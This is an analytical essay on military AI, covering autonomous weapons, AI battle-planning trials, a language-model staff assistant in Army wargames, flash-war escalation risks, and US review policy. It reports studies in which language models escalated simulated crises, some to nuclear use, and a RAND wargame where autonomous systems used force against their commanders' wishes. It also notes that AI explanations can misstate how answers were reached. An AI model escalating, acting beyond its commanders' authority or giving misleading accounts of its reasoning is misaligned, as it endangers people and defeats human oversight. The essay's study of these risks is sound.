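Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse with a target. But on a damaged city street, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He thinks soldiers can infer intent from context in a way that software matching statistical patterns cannot, and that more data and computing power will not remove this structural limit.

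Ramos's experience supports his case for better information more than his case against machine decisions. An officer with elite troops, air support and good communications still made the wrong choice, and we can't tell from one episode how often a machine would have done so. The fact that software works from statistical patterns doesn't settle the question either, because the safety of the child by the road depends on how often the soldier or the software gets it wrong. Ramos's argument about responsibility is stronger. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, which no program could have done. That is a reason to keep a person in charge even if software made fewer mistakes.

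Heller (2023), a legal scholar, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Few soldiers could match that ideal after twenty hours of fighting at high altitude. Machines do not get tired, angry or frightened. An uncrewed vehicle can also wait for a clearer view, because the army may lose only the vehicle if it waits too long. This advantage shrinks when it is protecting a platoon, since waiting then puts people at risk.

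In *Artificial Judgement*, three US officers, Gross, DeMaio and Ketchum (2018), favour automating fast responses to threats, such as countermeasures against incoming missiles, but would leave life-and-death decisions to people. They assert that no computer can match a human at assessing a situation with limited information, but offer no measurements to support this. They do ask how a computer's failure rate would compare with a person's.

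### Where a machine can win, and where nobody has a fair test

A machine can beat a person through speed alone when the response must be faster than people can act and the target is very likely to be a threat. A rocket about to hit an armoured vehicle meets both conditions. Automatically releasing flares from an aircraft against an incoming missile is an even easier case, because a false alarm wastes only flares. In the Vincennes and Patriot shootings, by contrast, the crews' main problem was identifying the aircraft, so a faster shot would not have helped.

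The evidence that machines can beat people by choosing better comes mainly from contests with fixed rules, where programs could practise millions or billions of times. Some parts of combat are similar, such as choosing the next turn in a dogfight or assigning ten interceptors to ten incoming drones. Even in dogfights, though, the evenly matched fight Kendall described suggests that as of 2024 software had no clear overall lead over an experienced pilot in a real fighter. Public accounts of the 2026 flights give no score that would change this.

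None of these contests fairly tests the ability to tell fighters from civilians, recognise surrender, see through deception or decide not to shoot. A fair test would give soldiers and software the same sensor feeds and time to decide. It would include fighters, civilians, wounded soldiers, people surrendering and people pretending to surrender, and it would count wrongful attacks separately from missed threats.

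The total number of mistakes would not be enough to show whether the soldiers or the software did better. Suppose the test has 1,000 encounters, 100 with fighters and 900 with civilians. The soldiers miss 20 fighters and shoot 18 civilians, while the software misses 2 fighters and shoots 27 civilians. The software makes 29 mistakes and the soldiers make 38, but the software shoots nine more civilians. Which did better depends on how much extra danger soldiers should accept to spare civilians, and people would have to decide that before the test began.

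## Can machines match commanders in planning battles and campaigns?

Nobody can score a battle plan with a formula like the one that decided the simulated dogfights. Suppose a corps staff has two plans for retaking a town. One would take five days with about 300 soldiers killed, and the other would take twelve days with about 100 killed. If ceasefire talks open in a week, the government may want the town before then. If there are no talks, it may accept the extra week to save about 200 lives. Software can estimate the days and the deaths, but it can't rank the plans until someone decides how many more deaths to accept to take the town a week sooner.

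Commanders also wait much longer for results at this level. A corps that cuts a supply road may not learn for months whether the enemy ran short of shells. The programs that mastered dogfights and StarCraft could practise millions of times, but there are few campaigns to learn from. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) cites the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions from the Korean War onwards.

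Even a perfect record over a few campaigns would prove little, because a planning program that fails one time in ten still has a 59 per cent chance of getting its first five right. To be 95 per cent confident that a program fails less than one time in ten, an army would need to see it succeed 29 times in a row. Human generals also get little practice at running campaigns, which is one reason Hill and Gerras doubt military intuition.

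The planning problem also changes as the enemy adapts. A general who sees the southern road under attack will move supplies to the northern one, so a plan that worked last month may fail this month because its success prompted the enemy to change routes.

### The Air Force's planning sprints

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test software for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. In DASH-1, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force claimed that the software made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. Some of that gain may have come from practice on the first scenario.

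DASH-2 tested only the narrow task of choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. Seven teams had two weeks to write the software. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the tools answered in less than ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said human staff had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the software's plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather.

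Subtle errors matter because people have to find them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each would need about five hours to check the solutions to one problem.

An officer does not have to check every plan a machine produces, but the result depends on how well the officer checks. Henley mentions one tool whose recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, though a possible correction would have raised this above 90 per cent. Suppose an officer looks through plans from a tool with the 70 per cent rate one at a time, never rejects a good one, and keeps the first that seems sound. An officer who spots nine in ten bad plans will end up with a bad one about 4 per cent of the time, and one who spots only half will do so about 18 per cent of the time.

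DASH-3, in September 2025, came closer to planning a battle. American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to solve problems that included planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft whose airfield had been damaged, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. They typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators judged 48 per cent of these viable and tactically valid. The best software took less than a minute and scored 97 per cent, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

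Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same guidance and weapons data, about 20 pages in all, but the people forgot or misremembered much of it. The company with the best tool had also reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so its software could use them.

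The published figures also compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. Neither account gives scores for the other tools or the best human team, or says whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. The organisers added weather by hand because the simulation could not fully represent it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

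Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is hard to dismiss. A real war would also give tired junior officers unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and software that stores every missile's range would help them. The experiment is good evidence that software can combine known facts into a workable short plan, but no one in it had to decide what the operation was for.

In May 2026, the Air Force continued the trials by linking three tools that identified possible targets, matched weapons to them and proposed courses of action. One battle manager said that a team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that a single task used to take, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later experiment in which the rules of engagement changed while the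 scenario was running. Neither article gives the share of plans that would have worked. Ohlund wants future trials to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would make them more like the decisions a corps commander faces.

### A language model on an army staff

The US Army War College tested software at a higher level of command and got much worse results. In late May 2025 it added Donovan, a language-model system made by Scale AI, to a week-long classified wargame with staff officers from US Army North, the army headquarters responsible for operations in North America. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that Donovan guessed at calculations, could not reason reliably about geography, and did not retain earlier work unless users managed its memory.

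A staff needs hundreds of travel times to keep two brigades from reaching the same bridge together. For example, if 100 trucks spaced 50 metres apart drive 90 km at 30 km per hour, the first arrives after three hours and the last about ten minutes later. A language model on its own may give a time that sounds right but is wrong, which is a serious fault in a planning assistant.

The calculation problem is probably the easiest to fix, because a language model can pass the sum to ordinary software. But the Pentagon programme that paid for Donovan's licences could not pay the company to make the improvements, so Donovan did not get better.

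Wilcox and Metcalf describe two more exercises from July 2025, when Donovan was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. In a game about the Pacific, a team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this after thirty minutes, but one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team adjusted late and nearly lost. Unlike an officer with seconds to review each target, this player deferred to the machine despite having time to check the plan and having already heard what was wrong with it.

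In the other exercise, trainee Army strategists drafted American policy after a Chinese cyber attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The facilitator noticed that none of the students had considered Taiwan and that Donovan had not prompted them to. At most, this shows that Donovan did not make up for a gap in the students' thinking, though Wilcox and Metcalf treat it as a failure of machine reasoning.

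Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and say the technology has already moved on. The 2025 games are good evidence about Donovan and GPT-4o but poor evidence about models released since. The evaluators' own preferences may also affect their judgments. In War Room (2024), War College researchers called an earlier AI adviser "extremely effective", and one of them had developed it. In *Agentic Warfare*, Scale AI itself concedes that wargame pilots have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide how the armed forces adopt AI. The War College planned another game for spring 2026, partly to set standards for judging such systems.

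### Thousands of simulated campaigns

If real campaigns are too rare for software to learn from, it might practise on simulated ones. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does research for the US military, is developing language-model tools to do much of the work of designing and running wargames (APL, *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*, 2025). Military staff normally prepare about three plans and play each out by hand. According to RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025), APL's approach would let staff try thousands of variations.

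APL has since set up GenWar Lab, a centre for this work due to open in 2026. Human players there would have AI staff advisers and could face AI enemy leaders, according to Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025). AFCEA, a defence technology association, reports that one of APL's tools works out the results of players' moves in about a minute. The US Army's Command and General Staff College has tried related uses of AI. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a large exercise in which a language model played the higher headquarters. In November 2025, novice planners used AI in a wargame, and the organisers thought it helped the novices get through more work and apply doctrine better.

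These projects make wargames faster and easier to run. None of the reported results compares a machine's campaign plan with a commander's. Running many simulations also can't make up for wrong assumptions about the enemy.

Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of success if the enemy counterattacks, but only 20 per cent if it withdraws behind a river. If the simulated enemy counterattacks in 80 per cent of runs, the plan succeeds in 76 per cent, and a thousand runs are enough to estimate this to within about three percentage points. But if the real enemy would counterattack only 30 per cent of the time, the true chance of success is 41 per cent, and more runs of the same simulation would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

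Simulation can still help if planners vary their assumptions about the enemy and look for plans that do tolerably well under most of them. This is practical for a staff that can run a thousand games, but usually not for one that plays out three plans by hand. Data from past wargames could make the simulated enemies more realistic, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, says that classified games still run largely without digital tools and that organisers collect data in a way that makes it unusable for training models.

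### Does cheap prediction make commanders more valuable?

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue, as Brookings does, that easier prediction makes people more important in war. When one of two goods used together becomes cheaper, the other becomes more valuable. Likewise, if machines make prediction easier, commanders will use more of it and will need more good data and clear judgement to go with it.

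DASH-3 fits this argument well. People wrote the software's guidance on what the commander wanted, and the winning company did extensive work on the data. The software then did the part that resembles prediction, estimating which combinations of aircraft, jammers and missiles would work. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument implies that good judgement will become more valuable, but not that many officers will exercise it. An army could need more judgement without needing more commanders, because one general might set the priorities for software that replaces 50 planners.

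In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay asks where the data and clear aims would come from. Commercial AI relies on plentiful data, frequent practice and stable laws, whereas war is rare, confusing and largely lawless. He therefore expects armed forces that adopt AI to surround it with more rules and procedures, and to use it more in settings that are already orderly. On this view, an air headquarters that publishes a daily schedule is a better candidate than a corps whose front has just collapsed.

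Lindsay's main historical case is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence project of the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought the system's software could never be reliable when first used. The designers could not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, and nobody could test the system under realistic conditions. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. Parnas mentions programmers flown by helicopter to Navy ships, and notes that a missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

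Parnas's objection only partly applies to campaign planning. A campaign lasts weeks or months, so there is usually time to fix a mistake once someone notices it. For example, programmers could correct a bad assumption about enemy fuel stocks before the next phase. But the long wait for results makes mistakes harder to notice.

### Can software make sense of an unfamiliar war?

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen think command is the wrong kind of problem for machine learning. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), they distinguish induction, which draws a general conclusion from past cases, from abduction, which looks for the best explanation of a particular and perhaps unprecedented set of facts.

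Hunter and Bowen say that machine learning is inductive, that war demands abduction at both the tactical and the strategic level, and that more data or computing power will not turn induction into abduction. Suppose scouts report that an enemy division has moved its field kitchens but left its guns in place. If kitchens moved before a retreat in 15 of 20 earlier cases, induction predicts a retreat. An officer reasoning abductively might wonder why anyone would leave guns without feeding their crews, and suspect that the guns are dummies, even if no enemy has tried this before.

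The DASH-3 result counts against a broad version of this claim, since software did well on problems that were new to the participants. But the problems came with the relevant facts. In one, the task was to gather intelligence on a strange electromagnetic signal, which is easier than explaining the signal. The missing Taiwan question at the War College looks more like a failure of abduction, but the students failed in the same way.

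Knowing how a system learned also isn't enough to establish what it can do. A language model trained on past text might still suggest that the guns are dummies, because people have written a great deal about deception. Researchers could test this fairly easily by planting such clues in an exercise and counting how often officers and software propose the right explanation. Hunter and Bowen have identified a serious difficulty but have not yet shown that it is permanent.

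Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that software can speed up Boyd's loop without improving orientation, which draws on a commander's culture and experience and affects what the commander notices. Johnson also doubts that armed forces can safely confine machines to the tactical level, because tactical decisions often have strategic effects and because software that filters information influences the people who decide. Annett and Giordano also warn of this influence.

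The Pacific game supports Johnson's last point. Donovan had no authority, but its plan framed the team's thinking for half an hour. The DASH trials provide little evidence about orientation, since people had already interpreted the situation when they wrote the briefing. Johnson's wider claim, that AI cannot reliably complement people in understanding a strategic situation, goes beyond the evidence. Software that reminded the DASH participants of facts they had forgotten would also have improved their understanding of the situation.

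In his book *I, Warbot* (2021), Kenneth Payne expects machines to be strong in tactics and weak in strategy. Salisbury (2021) explains in *Warbots*, a review of the book, that Payne bases this view on three kinds of creativity described by the philosopher Margaret Boden. Machines are excellent at exploratory creativity, which means searching the possibilities within a set of rules. They only appear to manage combinatorial creativity, which means joining existing ideas in new ways, and they cannot manage transformational creativity, which means changing the rules themselves.

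The experiments roughly match this pattern: the result was strong for short battle plans and weak at the theatre and policy levels. But they used different software, tasks and participants, so the level of command may not explain the difference. The Air Force's developers built tools for particular jobs, while the War College used a general-purpose language model that could not do arithmetic. Some of the 2021 argument is also out of date. Salisbury illustrates how narrow machines are with a chess program that is useless at Go, but officers now ask one language model to draft orders, play the enemy and summarise intelligence.

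Payne also wondered whether people working with a machine would rely on it too much or distrust it, and both have happened. The Pacific team held on to a bad plan, while leaders in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis hesitated over AI recommendations and decided more slowly, according to Hill and Blair's *Alien Oracles* (2025).

### A good plan that nobody can explain

In contrast to Payne, Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair, an officer at US Army Cyber Command, expect advanced AI to produce strategies better than any human's. They think the most creative ones will be the hardest to understand. Their example is Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg. Grant proposed to leave his supply lines and march deep into enemy territory to attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman expected disaster but obeyed, and the plan worked.

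A commander who receives such a plan from a machine must either carry it out without understanding it or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who accepts similar advice. Asking for an explanation may not help. Hill and Blair warn that software can give a plausible reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer. They propose having several independently developed systems work on the same problem. The commander could have more confidence in a plan the systems agree on, and people would investigate any disagreement. Similarly, artillery crews fire only after separate calculations of the aim match.

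The comparison with artillery is weaker than it looks, because a gun has one correct aim while a campaign may have many workable plans. Requiring the systems to agree could also filter out the brilliant plans that Hill and Blair want to keep. If each of three independent systems has a one-in-ten chance of finding a plan like Grant's, all three will find it only once in a thousand attempts. A better approach would be for one system to propose a plan and the others to look for ways to defeat it. They would still need to predict how the enemy will respond, and systems trained on the same histories may make the same mistakes.

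Sherman had also served under Grant and knew his record. A machine would need its own record, and there are too few campaigns to build one quickly. Commanders could start by trusting it with smaller decisions, such as the route for one brigade's fuel, and check the results each week. Success with these would be only modest evidence that it could plan a march on a city.

The reported experiments have not yet produced Hill and Blair's dilemma. The faulty DASH-2 plans did not account for practical details, and Donovan's Pacific plan needed more resources than the team had. Any competent officer could understand these mistakes once somebody pointed them out. For now, commanders are more likely to receive an ordinary plan with a hidden error than a brilliant one that nobody can follow.

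### Can a fast, adequate plan beat a slow, better one?

A fast plan wins if the slow one loses its advantage while the staff is still working on it. As a rough rule, the fast plan is better when

gap in chance of success < loss per hour of delay × hours saved

Suppose software produces a plan in one hour with a 60 per cent chance of success, while a staff takes eight hours to produce one that would have a 70 per cent chance if it were also ready in one hour. If the defender is digging in slowly and each hour of delay lowers that chance by half a percentage point, the staff's plan still has a 66.5 per cent chance and is better. If enemy reserves are arriving and each hour lowers it by two points, the staff's plan has only a 56 per cent chance and the software's is better. The two plans are equally likely to succeed if each hour of delay lowers the chance by about 1.4 points.

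By the same rule, the roughly 18 minutes that the DASH-3 software saved would matter little to a corps, amounting to 0.6 of a percentage point even at two points an hour. Its higher share of workable plans would matter far more, if the software kept that advantage on larger problems. Saving 18 minutes could matter a great deal to an air base with missiles on the way.

Larger delays can lose a campaign. Three War College researchers, writing for the Modern War Institute, recall the historian Marc Bloch, who served on a French army staff in 1940 and blamed the defeat partly on his commanders' slow and rigid thinking. They add that when a person and a computer play chess as a team, the person contributes nothing if each move is limited to 30 to 60 seconds. They conclude that machines may come to lead at the tactical and operational levels, but that people should stay central to strategy. Their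 chess example is a reason to keep people in operational planning too, because a staff with eight hours has much more than a minute to improve the machine's plan.

Plans can change too quickly for troops to carry them out. If a brigade needs two days to reach its starting position but receives a new plan every hour, it would have to change course before it arrived. Johnson quotes Boyd, who recognised this limit and wrote that the faster rhythm of the lower levels has to fit within the "larger and slower rhythm of the higher levels".

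A staff also learns by planning. Wilcox and Pfaff cite General Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and warn that taking people out of planning could lose some of its value. Suppose a plan keeps a brigade behind a river until the third day, but the enemy destroys the bridge on the second. Officers who wrote the plan know whether the brigade was waiting for fuel, guarding a flank or deceiving the enemy, and can decide what to change. If they had instead received the plan from software an hour before the attack, they would have to work out the reason during the battle.

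## Can people limit or stop fighting that runs at machine speed?

A flash war is escalation between opposing automated systems that react to each other faster than people can intervene. Nobody has fought one, so writers usually explain the danger by comparing it to the US stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. Trading programs from rival firms helped push prices down within minutes, and an automatic halt helped stop the fall.

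### The 2010 crash

In their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traced the crash to one large sale when traders were already nervous. At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund had set the program to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

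High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought many of these contracts at first. They avoid holding much for long, so they soon began selling too, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

The loop works like the chains of engagements described earlier. If each contract the fund sells changes hands m times in the next minute, the program sells another 0.09 × m contracts for each one sold. The selling slowly dies out when m is 11 but keeps growing when m is 12.

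Prices fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the fund's program kept selling for several more minutes. Some individual shares went on falling after the pause and briefly traded for a penny, but most had recovered by about 3 p.m.

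Economists still disagree about what caused the flash crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. If so, their programs could have made the crash worse without malfunctioning. The same could happen with weapons if two sets of reasonable rules combined badly.

### Where the comparison fails

The exchange could stop all trading in those futures at once, so no firm put itself at a disadvantage to a rival by stopping. No authority can do this to two armed forces at war. If only one side stops, the other can keep firing without being fired on.

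Markets also have ways to recover that wars lack. A falling price attracts buyers, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades. No one can undo the sinking of a ship, and the loss is more likely to bring retaliation than restraint.

Weapons are also much slower than share orders. A missile flying at 300 metres per second needs about 17 minutes to cover 300 km, and a warship at 30 knots needs more than five hours. But if two patrol boats are 3 km apart, the same missile arrives in ten seconds. A flash war is therefore most plausible between forces already within range of each other, or in cyber attacks and jamming, where no weapon has to travel.

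After that first exchange, people would often have time to think before more forces arrived, but they might still choose to escalate. A president who learns that an enemy machine has sunk a destroyer may order a much larger attack an hour later, when the only pressure to decide quickly comes from the public and the generals.

### Arguments and wargames

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes two swarms operating close together in a crisis. Each side could lose much of its force if the other fired first, so both would program their swarms to respond to the earliest signs of attack. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame might start the shooting. Each side can test its own swarm, but the two sides will never have tested them together.

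Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, considers the same danger in *When Speed Kills* (2019). He separates the effects of faster operations from those of weaker human control. Leaders who expect to lose a fight at machine speed may strike early, but commanders also want reliable weapons and have reason to avoid one that might start an unwanted fight. The main dispute is whether this caution would survive the pressure to match a rival's speed. Neither article can settle that with historical examples and reasoning.

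*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame of such a crisis in East Asia. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and they used these settings to signal resolve. Some systems on autonomous settings then used force in situations nobody had anticipated, against the wishes of the people in charge. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines were worse than people at interpreting signals, particularly attempts to calm things down.

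This was a single game, and its designers had to assume how the weapons would behave. They did not run the same crisis with slower weapons, so the game shows one way escalation could happen, but not how likely it is.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can run many more games when language models replace the players. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could choose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from waiting to a nuclear strike. They tested five models in three scenarios and scored each action for severity.

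All five models escalated in some games, often without an obvious reason. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. No people played the same games, so the study cannot show that the models were more aggressive than human leaders.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparter, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and they differed on particular actions. When the researchers had a model simulate a team's discussion, the simulated players agreed with one another far too easily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

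Newer models also escalated. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games against each other. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way or withdraw. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

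Payne's result about deadlines is the closest these studies come to the question of speed, but a deadline in a turn-based game only limits the number of moves. Software that controls a swarm doesn't write diplomatic messages or weigh nuclear threats, so the games provide almost no evidence about it. They are better evidence about the danger of asking a language model for strategic advice, although a model that recognises a game may treat nuclear weapons as just another move, and the list of available moves affects the result.

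### Limits set before the fighting

A commander can set limits in advance on where an autonomous weapon operates, for how long and against what. These limits work at any speed because the weapon applies them itself. The US Department of Defense requires its autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must stop or get further input from its operator.

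Limits on each weapon may not limit the battle, because a thousand drones can each stay within their own limits while the fighting grows. A limit on the total number of attacks would help. In the earlier example with an R of 1.2 and five-minute rounds, a force that must stop for new permission after 50 engagements reaches that limit after about 15 minutes, and a commander then has to decide whether the fight is worth continuing.

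Distance is another useful limit. If two drone swarms that fly at 20 metres per second stay 30 km apart, each side has 25 minutes' warning of an attack by the other. That would remove much of the danger in Altmann and Sauer's example, where the machines are so close that each side has to react at once.

An enemy could exploit the limits by sending cheap decoys until the swarm has used up its 50 attacks, or by moving its guns just outside the permitted area. Keeping the swarms apart also leaves ground unguarded.

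A rival can't verify a limit that exists only in software, but it can check the distance between forces with radar, satellites or its own patrols. The best argument for adopting limits that can't be verified is that many of them protect a force from its own mistakes, even if the rival has no limits. This argument is weaker for limits that give the enemy an advantage.

### Automatic halts

An automatic halt would stop a force from attacking when something looked wrong, such as a sudden rise in the number of attacks. The force's losses depend heavily on how long the halt lasts. In the earlier example of two forces of 100 units each, a side that holds fire for two minutes loses 20 units. If it holds fire for only the first five seconds, it loses less than one, so starting with 101 units would be enough for it to win.

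The five-second trading halt in Chicago was long enough because buyers could change their orders almost immediately, but an officer would barely have time to read the alert in five seconds. A halt long enough for a person to understand the situation could lose the battle, unless it stopped only new attacks and left defences against incoming missiles running.

Even people with time to intervene can make matters worse. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order, staff removed new code from seven servers where it was working properly, which increased the errors. They needed a simple way to stop everything before they looked for the cause.

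An enemy could also learn what triggers the halt and set it off just before an attack. Changing the trigger often or keeping it secret would make this harder, but would also make it harder for the two sides to stop together. They could agree in advance on a signal to cease fire, but neither could be sure that the other would obey it. One way around this is a partial halt, in which each side stops attacking one type of target for a minute and extends the pause only if the other does the same. This might work between patrol boats, where a minute's restraint adds little risk, but not for a ship with eight missiles heading toward it.

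### Human approval for widening a war

A government could let machines fight within a battle but require a person to approve any attack that crosses a border, brings in another country or uses a new class of weapon. These decisions usually allow more time. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes about 53 minutes to reach a depot 160 km away. It could take off while leaders decide and turn back at the border if approval has not arrived.

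People who argue for keeping a human decision at this level most often cite the case of Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre when its satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He later explained that he did not expect a nuclear war to start with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had misled the satellites, much like the glint that starts the shooting in Altmann and Sauer's example.

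Petrov could ask whether an attack made sense as well as whether the signal looked genuine. The pause was useful because he had reasons to doubt the alarm that the warning system did not take into account. The crew of the USS Vincennes also had time to think, but the captain received false reports and the ship shot down an airliner.

One case cannot show how often a person would make the right choice, and we don't know how many other officers would have done what Petrov did. He also had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors might have rejected the warning even if he had reported it as real. People remember the case partly because the alarm was false. If the missiles had been real, his doubts would have used up some of the few minutes of warning Soviet leaders had.

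Requiring human approval has drawbacks in conventional war too. A missile launcher just across the border may escape while leaders discuss it. If a drone must turn back when it receives no reply, the enemy can protect a depot by jamming the link. A government that is serious about human control has to accept this, because if the drone could go ahead without a reply, jamming would remove the human decision altogether.

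Compliance is easier to check here than with most limits on software, because everyone can see an attack on another country's territory. But the victim cannot tell whether a leader ordered the attack or a machine caused it by mistake. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not provide for inspections, but both governments have strong reasons of their own to follow it.

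US targeting doctrine allows machines a larger role. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026 that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them. The revision says US forces may need "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

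### Testing and senior review in the United States

Officials can test and review a weapon long before a battle, so the speed of the fighting doesn't stop them. Under Directive 3000.09, most new autonomous weapons need two rounds of senior approval. The Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before the weapon is fielded, with the acquisition chief replacing the research chief.

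Tests must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. A substantial change to its software, targets, mission or surroundings requires a new review. If developers update the software every week, someone has to judge each time whether the change is substantial.

Testing is least effective at finding rare failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 10,000 encounters, testers need about 30,000 encounters without such a mistake. Simulations can provide that many, but only against an imagined enemy. Altmann and Sauer's objection still applies, because no rival will agree to test its swarm jointly.

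The exemptions from senior review leave another gap, because they also cover operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Two uncrewed boats with automatic defences, watching each other at close range, could plausibly start a flash war. The boats' weapons would still need testing, but the officials best placed to consider escalation might never review them.

Breaking Defense reported that officials can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, and that no weapon had needed the review by 2019. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

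CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would extend the directive to more of the software between sensor and weapon. That would fit the way modern forces attack targets, but it could leave a few senior officials with thousands of ordinary data tools to review.

The January 2023 version may not last much longer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. It called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by late November. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

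A rival that skips review may field a weapon first, but the Patriot shootings showed that saving months is not worth fielding a weapon that attacks its own side. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the standard of human judgement as requiring commanders to be able to understand, intervene in and override a system when necessary. Testers should check whether a person can use the override in time, as well as whether it works.

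Outsiders have much less information. A Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can act autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of the policy for using them. A rival that captured one of these weapons could learn what it can do, but not what its operators are allowed to do with it.

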